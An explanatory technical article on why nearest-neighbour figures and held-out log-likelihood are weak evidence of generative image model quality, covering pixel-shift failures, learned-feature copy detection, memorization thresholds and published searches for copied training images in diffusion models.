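# Why nearest-neighbour lookups and log-likelihood scores are weak evidence for generative model quality

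## What the two checks are meant to show

A generative model represents a probability distribution over some kind of data, such as photographs, speech or text, and can usually produce new items of that kind. Image generators and language models are familiar examples. Showing that a generative model is good is harder than showing that a photo-labelling program is good, because anyone can count the program's wrong labels, while a newly generated photograph has no correct answer to compare it with.

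Many papers use two kinds of evidence to support claims about the quality of a generative model. One is a figure that places generated images beside the most similar training images, which is meant to show that the model did not copy. The other is the log-likelihood, which measures how much probability the model gives to real examples held out of training. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) gave short arguments that each is weaker evidence than it looks, and papers on evaluation still cite these arguments.

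### Drawing samples and evaluating probabilities

Let $p$ be the distribution of the real data and $q$ the model's distribution. The aim is for $q$ to match $p$. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, give the example of a model that makes pictures of cats, whose $q$ should approximate the distribution of all possible cat pictures. Nobody can write that distribution down. The builder has only a finite collection of examples from it, trains the model on most of them, and keeps the rest as held-out data that the model never sees in training.

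There are two things one might want to do with $q$. Drawing a sample means running the model to get one new item, such as an image. Evaluating $q$ goes the other way: take some given item, perhaps a photograph from a camera, and compute the probability that the model assigns to it. (Where the data are continuous, this is a probability density, which unlike a probability can exceed one.)

Many generative models allow either sampling or likelihood computation but not both. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator network turns random numbers into images while a second network tries to tell those images from real ones. The generator produces some images more often than others, so it has a distribution $q$, but there is no formula for $q$. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) compares the generator to a simulator, which produces outputs without giving any way to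 compute how likely a particular output was. Energy-based models make both tasks difficult. A network gives every image a raw score, and turning scores into probabilities means dividing by a total over all possible images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this total as intractable for most high-dimensional problems. Sampling from these models also typically takes a long random walk.

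Autoregressive models can both compute the probability of an image and generate new images. They treat an image as a long sequence of values and predict each value from the ones before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the probability of the whole image, and drawing each value in turn from its predicted distribution produces a new image.

### Fit, realism and novelty

Much of the confusion about the two checks comes from the word "quality", which covers at least three properties. Fit is how close $q$ is to $p$ as a whole, including whether every kind of image appears in the right proportion. Realism is how much each individual sample looks like a real image. Novelty means that the samples are not copied from the training set.

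A model that fit the data perfectly, with $q = p$, would also make realistic images and would repeat its training examples no more often than fresh data do. An imperfect model can easily do well on one of fit, realism and novelty while doing badly on another. For example, a model that produced the same flawless cat photograph every time would be realistic but fit the data very poorly, and one that produced television static would be novel but neither realistic nor a good fit.

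*Feature Likelihood Divergence* (Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly different division, into fidelity, diversity and novelty, where diversity is part of fit. It also describes a model called copycat, which outputs training images. Copycat gets a perfect zero on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a popular score that compares summary statistics of generated and real images. This happens because the usual protocol takes the training images as the real ones.

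Copycat is an extreme case of memorization, in which a model reproduces training examples exactly or nearly. Memorization is one form of overfitting, which means fitting the particular training examples better than the distribution they came from. A model can also overfit without producing copies. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) defines memorization without using generated samples, by how far the model's density at a training example drops when that example is left out of the training data.

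The nearest-neighbour figure is meant to show that a model's samples are new. It also indirectly supports a claim of realism, because attractive samples count for little if the model copied them from the training set. Log-likelihood on held-out data is meant to show how well the model fits the data. It does not measure realism directly either, but in practice people treat it as evidence of more than fit. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, says that lower values of a rescaled log-likelihood "indicate a better generative model" without specifying in what sense.

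The property that matters depends on how the model is used. Theis and colleagues point out that compression needs a model that gives enough probability to every plausible image, whereas someone filling in the missing part of a picture may need only one plausible result.

### What a log-likelihood measures

Given held-out examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the average log-likelihood is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log q(x_n),$$

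and higher is better. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, as the probability of any one whole image is tiny. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, with base-2 logarithms the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Where a model makes the calculation convenient, its builders nearly always report the result, according to *Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models* (2020).

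The reason for trusting this number is its link to a measure of the gap between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log q(x)]}_{\text{cross-entropy}} \; - \; \underbrace{\left(-\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log p(x)]\right)}_{\text{entropy of the data}}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_p$ is an average over real data. The held-out average, with its sign flipped, estimates the cross-entropy. The entropy is the randomness in the data themselves, which no model can remove. The divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, which is the extra log-loss from using $q$ in place of $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions match.

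For example, suppose a coin is fair and the model gives heads a probability of 3/4. The model's average loss is half of $-\log_2 0.75$ plus half of $-\log_2 0.25$, about 1.21 bits per toss. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, so the divergence is about 0.21 bits.

Since the entropy does not depend on the model, raising the average log-likelihood is equivalent to lowering the divergence. But the divergence is asymmetric. As Lai and colleagues note, it is infinite if a model gives zero probability to something that really occurs. Giving probability to images that never occur increases the divergence only by leaving less probability for real ones. A model can therefore have an excellent likelihood and mostly poor samples.

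For images, researchers usually report bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of values in the image. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour photographs, are 32 by 32 pixels with three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so each has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A difference of 0.01 bits per dimension is therefore about 31 bits, or 21 nats, per image. This means the better model gives a held-out image, on (geometric) average, more than a billion times the probability that the worse one does. Researchers do rank models in published comparisons by differences in the second decimal place.

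*Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) reports typical scores on CIFAR-10, in bits per value. A model that treats all 256 possible values as equally likely scores 8.00, because $2^8 = 256$. A multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve in many dimensions, scores 4.70. The paper's three main autoregressive networks scored 3.14, 3.07 and 3.00 on held-out images. The best of them scored 2.93 on its own training images, and the gap of 0.07 is a sign of mild overfitting that could not have been detected without held-out data. A compression program built on that network could store an image without loss in about 3 bits per value plus a small overhead, which is about 1,150 bytes instead of 3,072.

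Nobody knows what a perfect model would score, because the entropy of natural images is unknown. Any model's cross-entropy is an upper bound on that entropy, as *Information-driven design of imaging systems* (2024) explains, so a score of 3.00 leaves open whether the best possible score is 2.9 or 1.5. The gap between a model's score and the best possible score is a KL divergence, which is also hard to estimate. Gao, Sun and Su (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison*, cite a result that the error in estimating a KL divergence from $n$ samples of each distribution can shrink as slowly as $n^{-2/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For 3,072 dimensions, halving the error at that rate would take $2^{1536}$ times as many samples.

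Comparing two models is far easier. The entropy is the same in both divergences, so it cancels, leaving the average difference between the two log-likelihoods on the same held-out data. Gao and colleagues prove that KL is the only member of a broad family of divergences for which this works. They compare 100-step and 50-step versions of a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. The 100-step version's average log-likelihood is 17.02 higher, with a confidence interval from 16.63 to 17.40. So log-likelihood is a sound way to rank models by fit, but the difference doesn't show how far the better model is from $p$.

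### What the nearest-neighbour figure is for

A nearest-neighbour figure shows each generated sample next to the training image closest to it, found by computing the sample's distance to every image in the training set. The distance is traditionally Euclidean, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two images' corresponding values. The reader then compares the pairs by eye.

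*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), the paper that introduced GANs, showed samples of handwritten digits, faces and small photographs, with a final column of nearest training examples. The caption says this column is there "to demonstrate that the model has not memorized the training set". The reasoning is that a copied sample would look like its nearest neighbour, because that neighbour would be the original, so samples that look different from their neighbours are not copies. This assumes that the lookup finds the original whenever there is one. Using the check to rule out overfitting in general also assumes that overfitted models copy training examples. Theis and colleagues challenged both assumptions, the first by shifting images a pixel or two.

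Researchers still use nearest-neighbour lookups. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) describes them as the most common way to detect memorization. Researchers now often compare features, the lists of numbers that a trained network computes for an image, instead of raw pixels. In *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used features to search all 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and concluded from the resulting figure that their model makes novel images "rather than merely memorizing training samples". They also made a comparison that the 2014 figure lacked. Their samples had an average similarity of 0.850 to the nearest training image, against 0.890 for held-out photographs. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, though an average could still hide a small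 number of copies.

### The setting and thesis of the 2015 note

GANs explain much of the timing, because they were new and made interesting images, but nobody could compute the probability they gave to a held-out image. Goodfellow and colleagues instead used a Parzen window estimate. They drew samples from the model, centred a small Gaussian on each, and computed the log-likelihood of test data by treating the average of these Gaussians as the model's distribution. On handwritten digits the GAN scored 225, against 214 for the best of three earlier models, and on faces it came second. They warned that the method has rather high variance and does badly in high dimensions, but they knew of nothing better. A year later, *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks* (2015) used the same method with the same caveats.

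Lucas Theis, Aäron van den Oord and Matthias Bethge posted their note in November 2015 and published it the following year at the International Conference on Learning Representations. They understood why people treated one kind of evidence as a substitute for another, because a model with zero KL divergence produces perfect samples, and looking at samples works well in low dimensions.

"A note on the evaluation of generative models" argues that for high-dimensional data such as images, average log-likelihood, Parzen window estimates and the visual quality of samples are largely independent, so a model that does well on one need not do well on the others. It also argues that a nearest-neighbour figure reveals only the most obvious overfitting. Researchers should therefore test a generative model on the task they want it for.

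They presented most of this as already known but underappreciated, and they did not ask anyone to give up log-likelihood or stop looking at samples. They wrote that judging samples by eye is clearly appropriate when the goal is to make images. Van den Oord's paper on autoregressive models, which appeared two months later, included both log-likelihoods and samples. It has since become common to report separate numbers for sample quality and likelihood. For example, *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (2025) measures sample quality with FID on 50,000 generated images and likelihood with bits per dimension on test images.

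## How a shift of a few pixels defeats a nearest-neighbour lookup

A nearest-neighbour figure depends on a search that finds the right training image to put beside each sample. The search treats an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright). For two images $x$ and $y$ with $d$ values each, the Euclidean distance is

$$\|x-y\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-y_i)^2}.$$

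The lookup returns the training image with the smallest distance. Dividing the sum by $d$ before taking the root gives the root-mean-square (RMS) difference, which is easier to read because it is a typical difference per value on the 0 to 255 scale. Both versions rank the training images the same way, since $d$ is the same for every image in a collection.

The formula compares each value only with the value at the same position in the other image. If a picture moves sideways by one pixel, each value is compared with a different value, even though the picture looks the same to a person.

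### The shift experiment

Theis and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. They built a training set by cropping the top-left 28 by 28 pixels from each of the 50,000 training images. They then moved the crop window one pixel down and one pixel to the right four times, cropping every image again after each move. This gave them four sets of query images. The correct match for each query was the unshifted crop from the same photograph.

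The queries were almost perfect copies, with no pixels redrawn by a network. A one-pixel shift keeps 27 × 27 of the original crop's 784 pixels in view, or 93%, and a four-pixel shift keeps 73%. Yet in both examples that Theis and colleagues printed, a two-pixel shift was enough to make the lookup return a different photograph. They also estimated from 1,000 images how often the lookup still found the right original at each shift, and published the result as a curve. The test was lenient, because a copy from a generative model would probably contain small errors as well as any shift.

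### Why the copy ends up so far away

In an image of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each two pixels wide, the pixel values in every row are 0, 0, 255, 255 and so on. Shifting the image one pixel to the left changes each row to 0, 255, 255, 0 and so on. Half of the pixels stay the same and the other half change by 255, so the RMS difference from the original is $\sqrt{255^2/2}$, about 180. A plain grey image in which every pixel is 127.5 has an RMS difference of only 127.5 from both the original and the shifted stripes. If the training set contained the original stripes and the grey image, and a model produced the shifted stripes, the lookup would therefore return the grey image. A two-pixel shift is worse, because it turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, which is the largest possible distance between two images.

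Whether the lookup fails depends on the width of the stripes. If they are $w$ pixels wide, a one-pixel shift changes one pixel in $w$, and the RMS difference is $255/\sqrt{w}$. This equals the distance to grey when the stripes are four pixels wide. When they are 16 pixels wide, the difference is only 64, well below that distance, and the lookup works.

The same calculation works for any image, if one ignores the edges. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the image's pixel values, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between each pixel and the one that replaces it after the shift. The mean squared difference between the image and its shifted copy is then $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, while the mean squared difference between the image and a flat image of the same average brightness is $\sigma^2$. So the flat image is nearer to the original than the shifted copy is whenever $\rho$ is below one half, as in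 the stripe example, where $\rho$ is zero.

Neighbouring pixels in most photographs are much more strongly correlated than that, so flat grey is rarely the problem. More often, the shifted copy is farther away than a different photograph with a similar rough layout and less contrast, such as one with a bright top half and a dark bottom half. If $\rho$ is 0.6, the shifted copy lies at a mean squared difference of $0.8\sigma^2$. An unrelated photograph with the same average brightness, half the contrast and a correlation of 0.5 with the query lies at $\sigma^2 + 0.25\sigma^2 - 0.5\sigma^2 = 0.75\sigma^2$, which is nearer. Fine detail adds to an image's distance from everything that does not match it exactly, including its own shifted copy. Smooth images add little distance of their own, so they turn up as nearest neighbours of many images that they do not resemble.

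Theis and colleagues note that a larger training set makes a wrong neighbour more likely. The distance from a shifted crop to its original stays fixed, but each added image might be closer. Suppose one in 50,000 unrelated photographs is closer to a given shifted crop than its original is. With 50,000 training images, the lookup has about a 37% chance of returning the original. With the 1.28 million images of ImageNet and the same odds per image, the chance is below one in a hundred billion.

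People who work on image processing knew about this weakness long before anyone applied it to generative models. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, examined the square of the RMS difference, which had been the standard measure of image quality for more than fifty years. They altered a photograph of Einstein in several ways and computed the mean squared error of each version against the original:

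| Change to the photograph | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Blurring | 308 |
| Added random noise | 309 |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 309 |
| Slight rotation | 577 and 590 |
| Slight zoom out | 694 |
| Slight sideways shift | 871 and 873 |

The shifted versions look as good as the original, yet they score almost three times worse than the blurred, noisy and compressed ones, which are visibly damaged. Wang and Bovik trace this to assumptions built into the formula, one of which is that the arrangement of the pixels is irrelevant. Scrambling the pixels of two images in the same way does not change the error between them. Edges, textures and outlines exist only in the arrangement, so the error does not reflect whether an edge is still present one pixel away.

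### Copies that pass the test

A model could therefore store its training images, shift each one by a couple of pixels, and produce a nearest-neighbour figure that shows no sign of copying. Theis and colleagues say that a model storing transformed training images "can trivially pass" the test. They suggest showing several neighbours instead of one and using a distance closer to human perception, both of which help against shifts. The objection soon became part of the standard advice. Borji (2018) repeats it in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* and adds, more generally, that a good measure should hardly change when generated faces move by a few pixels.

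Such a model can arise unintentionally. Training programs routinely alter images, for example by mirroring them, so a model can memorize a version that the stored training set does not contain. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, encountered this problem with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Its training program takes a random square crop of any photograph that is not square, so checking whether a generated image copies such a photograph requires trying every possible alignment of the two.

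For small images, trying the alignments is practical. Allowing shifts of up to four pixels in each direction gives 9 × 9 = 81 positions, or 162 with mirror images, so the search takes 162 times as long. The extra comparisons let the lookup find shifted and flipped copies, but they don't help with copies that are slightly larger, slightly rotated or a different colour.

Wrong neighbours also turn up among real photographs. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) describes a search for duplicates between a new training collection and a CIFAR-10 test set. For one test image, a nearly identical picture lay at a Euclidean distance of 7.76, but an entirely different picture was closer, at 7.69. The same object in another colour could also be further away than an unrelated image. The researchers ended up checking the 100 closest candidates for every test image by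 eye. The near-duplicate at 7.76 was still among the five closest, so a reader shown all five would have found it.

A small distance to a training image can also wrongly suggest copying. Carlini and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models on halves of CIFAR-10 and drew about a million images from them. They first counted an image as a copy if its RMS difference from some training image was under 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 13 brightness levels out of 255. Nearly all the images that met this strict threshold were plain blue skies or green landscapes, which are close to hundreds of other images without being copies of any of them.

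Carlini and colleagues checked whether a generated image's nearest training image was unusually close. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other training images were about as close. A genuine copy was further from its original, at 0.07, but almost all the other training images were more than 0.2 away. The researchers therefore divided each generated image's distance to its nearest training image by half its average distance to the 50 closest training images. Using this measure, they found 1,280 different training images that the models had reproduced, about 2.5% of the dataset.

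A simpler version of this idea is now common. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) counts a sample as memorized if its squared distance to the nearest training image is at most a fixed fraction of its squared distance to the second nearest. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies such a rule to 1,000 generated images per model, and requires the nearest image to be at least 1.5 times closer than the second. Comparing the two distances solves the problem with the sky images. But the distances are still computed on raw pixels, so if a shift moves a copy about as far from its original as from unrelated images, the ratio is close to one and the rule misses the copy. The rule can also miss copies of duplicated images. If the training set contains the same photograph twice with tiny differences,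 a near copy of it has two neighbours at about the same distance, so it isn't counted as memorized. Such duplicates are fairly common. Carlini and colleagues ran an automatic duplicate finder on CIFAR-10, and it removed 5,275 of the 50,000 training images. Their own method averages over 50 neighbours, which makes it much less sensitive to a single duplicate.

### Why a match counts for more than a miss

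Two detailed photographs taken independently almost never agree closely on thousands of pixel values, so when the lookup finds a close match for a detailed sample, copying is by far the most likely explanation. Finding no match does not show that the model makes new images, because the same result is expected if it makes shifted, rotated or recoloured copies.

In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained small diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10 and drew 500 samples from each. They counted a sample as a copy if it lay within a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images. The model trained on only 100 images produced 483 copies, the one trained on 500 produced 103, and those trained on 2,000 or more produced none. A plain pixel lookup is enough to detect copying as extensive as the first model's.

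Majhi and Bagchi then tested the pixel rule on 1,826 images that Stable Diffusion had generated from prompts known to trigger memorized pictures. Other researchers had already confirmed the memorized pictures by reverse image search. The pixel rule found only 39 copies, which came from 5 of the 61 source pictures. Majhi and Bagchi conclude that the model mostly reproduces a picture's layout and not its exact pixels. Some of the prompts may have produced something new on a given try, so these counts don't show exactly how many copies the lookup missed. But an auditor using only the pixel lookup would have found nothing for 56 of the 61 pictures that the model is known to have memorized.

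Papers still treat the failure to find a matching training image as proof that a model has not memorized or overfit its training data. *Distance Marching for Generative Modeling* (2026) shows samples with their three nearest training images by pixel distance, and says that the large distances and different content "confirm that our model does not memorize training data". But a shifted copy of a detailed image would also be a large pixel distance from the original, so the only useful evidence is the visual comparison, which covers only the neighbours that the search returned. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025) shows ten neighbours per sample, after reducing each image to 100 numbers that capture its main patterns of variation. That is a better search, because those patterns are mostly coarse and small shifts change them less. The paper concludes that the model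 is not prone to overfitting, but finding no copies doesn't show this, because a model can overfit without copying.

A better distance measure does not make up for checking too few samples. *TraceDiffusion* (2026) checked five generated images with five measures, one of them pixel distance, and found no near-duplicates. It concludes only that the models do more than reproduce what they have seen, which five images reasonably support. Five images could not rule out frequent copying, though. If one sample in five were a copy, and the search never missed one, five samples would still contain no copies about a third of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching a model that copies in 1% of its samples, a check needs about 300 samples, more than most figures have room for.

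## What changes when the lookup uses learned features

The shift experiment is evidence only against Euclidean distance on raw pixels. Theis and colleagues wrote that a perceptual distance or a figure with several neighbours would reduce the problem, but they tested neither. They also objected that a model can overfit without producing anything close to a copy, which holds for every distance. But searching for neighbours with a trained network follows their advice about shifts, and their 2015 note gives no reason to think that such a search misses copies. Reasons to think so come from later work on copy detection and from attempts, mostly since 2022, to find copied images in the output of large image generators.

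### From images to similarity scores

A feature-space lookup begins with a network that has already learned some other task. The auditor runs every training image through it and keeps the list of numbers that it computes near its last layer, called an embedding. Each generated image goes through the same network. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity,

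$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. The auditor ranks the training images by their similarity to each sample, and then either prints the closest ones beside the sample, as with pixels, or sets a threshold and counts every sample above it as a copy.

Embeddings also make large searches practical. A 512 by 512 colour image has 786,432 values, while an embedding often has 512. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues compared embeddings to look for duplicates among Stable Diffusion's 160 million training images, because comparing all the pairs by pixels would have taken too much computation.

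Whether the search finds an altered copy depends on how much the alteration changes the image's embedding. If cropping barely changes the embedding, a cropped copy stays close to its original. But two unrelated images can also have similar embeddings if they differ mainly in ways the embedding does not capture.

### Which changes an embedding absorbs

Image-generation papers most often use Inception, a classifier trained to sort ImageNet photographs into a thousand categories. FID compares images using Inception's features. A good classifier gives similar outputs for all pictures of goldfish, wherever the fish is in the frame, so its embeddings change little under small shifts. But the embeddings of two different goldfish photographs are also close together, which makes a copy hard to tell from another picture of the same kind.

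Self-supervised networks learn without category labels. SimCLR, one such method, trains a network to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same image and dissimilar embeddings to different images. The alterations include cropping, mirroring, blurring and colour changes. Self-supervised networks have done poorly at copy detection, even though SimCLR's training resembles that task. In *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022) tested methods on a million reference images and 50,000 queries, 10,000 of which were altered copies of a reference. They scored each method out of 100 on how well a single similarity threshold separated copies from everything else. SimCLR scored 13.1, and DINO, a later self-supervised network, scored 32.2.

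Their own network, SSCD, scored 61.5. They started from SimCLR and added alterations that people make to images online, including rotation, JPEG compression and overlaid text and emoji. In a few training examples they also blended two images or pasted part of one into another. The largest single gain, from 33.0 to 50.4, came from a penalty that pushes each embedding away from its nearest neighbour among other images. In a preliminary experiment, strengthening this penalty improved copy detection but lowered accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs. Copy detection requires spreading out similar scenes that a classifier benefits from packing together.

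*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) compared ten networks on ten image collections. Some of the collections tested whether a network could find other photographs of the same building. For others, the researchers made partial copies, for example by cutting an object or background out of one photograph, altering it and pasting it into another. The table gives the mean average precision of four of the networks on three of the collections. A score of 100 means that every correct match ranks above every wrong one.

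| Network | Same building, Paris photographs | Object or background pasted into another photograph | One patch kept, the other 80% redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin (ImageNet classifier) | 72.1 | 24.5 | 14.8 |
| CLIP (matches images to captions) | 68.9 | 20.4 | 8.8 |
| DINO (self-supervised) | 45.4 | 46.4 | 95.9 |
| SSCD (copy detection) | 45.8 | 67.0 | 96.1 |

The networks that recognise buildings best are the worst at finding partial copies. Inception was not among the ten tested, but Swin learned the same classification task, so there is little reason to expect Inception to do much better. A lookup that uses classifier or CLIP features can therefore return images with the same subject as the sample but miss the photograph the model partly copied. SSCD does far better, but scores only 67 on pasted objects and backgrounds.

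Pizzi and colleagues list other weaknesses of SSCD. It is imprecise on images that consist entirely of text, because its training includes overlaid text. It can match two separate photographs of the same landmark, and it has trouble with collages, where the copied part may fill only a small area.

### Copies of part of an image

Using one embedding for a whole image causes part of the trouble with collages. Somepalli and colleagues give the example of a generated picture with a car taken from one photograph and a tree taken from another. An auditor would want the picture to be close to both photographs. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the photographs is at most the sum of their distances to the picture, so they would also have to be close to each other, although they share nothing.

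To avoid this, Somepalli and colleagues divided each embedding into chunks, compared corresponding chunks and kept the highest similarity. In a transformer network, each chunk mainly describes one patch of the image, so one copied patch can be enough for a match. They used this method for the DINO scores in the table. When they later applied DINO and SSCD to Stable Diffusion, the two networks often flagged the same samples, but DINO also returned matches with lower pixel similarity.

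*The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) tested this more directly, using 100 reference images to build pairs that were exact copies, shared 50% or 25% of their patches, or had nothing in common. It scored the pairs with SSCD and with PDF-Embedding, which predicts how alike two images look on a scale from 0 to 5. Both measures could detect a broad resemblance, but they were less reliable for judging how much had been reused when the copying was partial. Among pairs that PDF-Embedding scored 5, the share of visual material in common, by the paper's own measure, ranged from 0.04 to 0.93, so a high score could mean a copy or a new picture in a very similar style.

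A lookup can also combine several embeddings. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) fuses patch-level, whole-image and texture features into one score and tests it on 1,200 pairs of images. Only about 25 of the pairs are exact copies, so missing one lowers the detection rate by about four percentage points. The thousand or so non-copies are also easier to rule out than those in a real search, because they pair each image with a random one from the same class. A real lookup compares each sample with the most similar image out of perhaps millions.

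### Where to put the threshold

The threshold for SSCD similarity varies between papers. Somepalli and colleagues looked for copying among samples that scored above 0.5. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) counts a prompt as memorized if at least one of 20 images generated from it scores above 0.7 against the prompt's training image. An image that scored 0.6 would pass the first threshold but not the second.

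No single similarity threshold suits every kind of image. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports high scores that came only from simple textures, which is the blue-sky problem again in feature space. *MONET* (2026), a project to build a large captioned image dataset, used SSCD to remove near-duplicates and shows false matches at 0.91 and 0.92 between images that share a template. A threshold high enough to exclude those pairs would also miss many heavily edited copies, which tend to score lower than exact ones.

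The right threshold also depends on the size of the search. Suppose an unrelated training image scores above the threshold against a given sample once in every hundred million comparisons. About 11% of samples will have at least one false match if the auditor searches 12 million images, and about 98% will if the auditor searches 400 million. A threshold that worked on a small training set can therefore produce mostly false alarms on a large one. Auditors can measure the rate of false matches with images the model did not train on, though few papers that use a fixed threshold do so.

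### The closest-to-second-closest rule

On CIFAR-10, a fixed threshold on pixel distance flagged plain skies and landscapes as memorized. Carlini and colleagues then tried SSIM, which compares local patterns in two images, and distances between CLIP embeddings. Neither could reliably identify memorized images with a fixed threshold, so they turned to relative distances.

The simpler and more common rule uses only the two nearest images. With $d_1$ and $d_2$ as the distances from a sample to the closest and second-closest training images, the sample counts as memorized if

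$$d_1^2 \le c\,d_2^2$$

for some fixed $c$ between 0 and 1. The usual choice is $c=1/3$, which means that the closest image must be at least 1.73 times closer than the next. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* calls the value somewhat arbitrary, since its only support is that it worked well on the collections people tried.

Papers also apply the constant differently. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies one third to the plain distances instead of their squares, so the closest training image must be three times closer than the second closest, which is the same as $c=1/9$. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* uses a factor of 1.5, which corresponds to $c=0.44$. A sample that is twice as close to one training image as to any other counts as memorized under the usual rule and in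 *Smoothing the Score Function*, but not in *Early Signatures*. The percentages of memorized samples in different papers are therefore not directly comparable. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) also reports average distances to many neighbours to avoid depending on one rule.

Duplicates in the training set can make the rule miss a copy. Suppose a photograph appears there in two versions a distance $\varepsilon$ apart, and the model produces a copy at distance $\delta$ from the closer version. Then $d_1=\delta$, and by the triangle inequality $d_2$ is at most $\delta+\varepsilon$. The copy can count as memorized only if $\delta\le\sqrt{c}\,(\delta+\varepsilon)$, which for $c=1/3$ means $\delta\le1.37\,\varepsilon$. If the two versions are identical, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the rule misses any copy that isn't exact.

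In the opening example of Carlini and colleagues' paper, Stable Diffusion reproduced a portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz at a root-mean-square distance of 0.031 from the training photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1. Saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by only about 0.02 on average. If the training set also held a version of the photograph saved this way, the limit would be 0.027, and the rule would not count the generated portrait as a copy, even though it obviously is one.

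The training images a model is most likely to copy are often the ones with the most duplicates. Somepalli and colleagues found that training images with an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to a Stable Diffusion sample appeared on average 34 times in the collection they searched, compared with about 12 times for a random image. Even Carlini and colleagues' average over 50 neighbours fails once an image appears 50 times, because all 50 neighbours are then the same image.

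Learned features do not remove this problem and can make it worse. SSCD gives a cropped or recoloured version of a photograph nearly the same features as the original, so images that were far apart in pixel distance become nearly tied. An auditor can first remove duplicates from the set being searched, without changing the model's training set. *MONET* used SSCD to remove 5.22 million images that a simpler method had missed. Even without duplicates, the rule on pixel distances misses a familiar cartoon character in a new position, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out.

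### The searches of 2022 and 2023

Two groups used such lookups to test whether diffusion models copy training images, and they defined copying very differently. Somepalli and colleagues counted a generated image as replicating training content if it contained an object, in the foreground or background, that appeared identically in a training image, apart from minor changes such as those made by data augmentation. They did not turn this definition into a fixed similarity score, and left readers to judge borderline cases.

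*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* first tested small diffusion models trained on faces. A model trained on 300 images mostly produced copies, and one trained on 3,000 copied occasionally. Samples from a model trained on the full set of about 30,000 were no closer to the training images than the training images were to each other. The paper also tested a larger model by generating 1,000 images for each of 100 ImageNet classes, and found no significant copying.

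Stable Diffusion, which was trained on more than two billion images, sometimes copied from them. Somepalli and colleagues generated an image from each of 9,000 randomly chosen training captions and used SSCD to search 12 million training images for matches. About 170 of the generated images, or 1.88%, had a similarity score above 0.5, and many of these contained a copied object or background. None matched the image whose caption was the prompt. Certain phrases could trigger copying. When a prompt included "Canvas Wall Art Print", about one image in five contained the same sofa, copied from a training image.

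Carlini and colleagues studied whether an attacker could recover whole training images. They counted an image as extracted if a method that was not given the image could make the model generate something within a small distance of it. For Stable Diffusion, that distance was a root-mean-square difference of 0.15. Their stricter definition, eidetic memorization, also limits how many training images may lie within that distance of the extracted one. This distinguishes copying a rare image from copying one with many near-duplicates in the training set.

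"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in all. Independent samples should differ, so the paper searched for prompts that kept producing the same picture. If at least 10 of the 500 images were nearly identical, it treated the picture as a likely copy and only then compared it with the training data. It measured the similarity between outputs tile by tile, because otherwise many pictures with grey backgrounds looked alike. This method found 94 training images within the distance threshold, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109. With Google's Imagen, a larger model trained on less data, the same method recovered 23 images from only 1,000 prompts.

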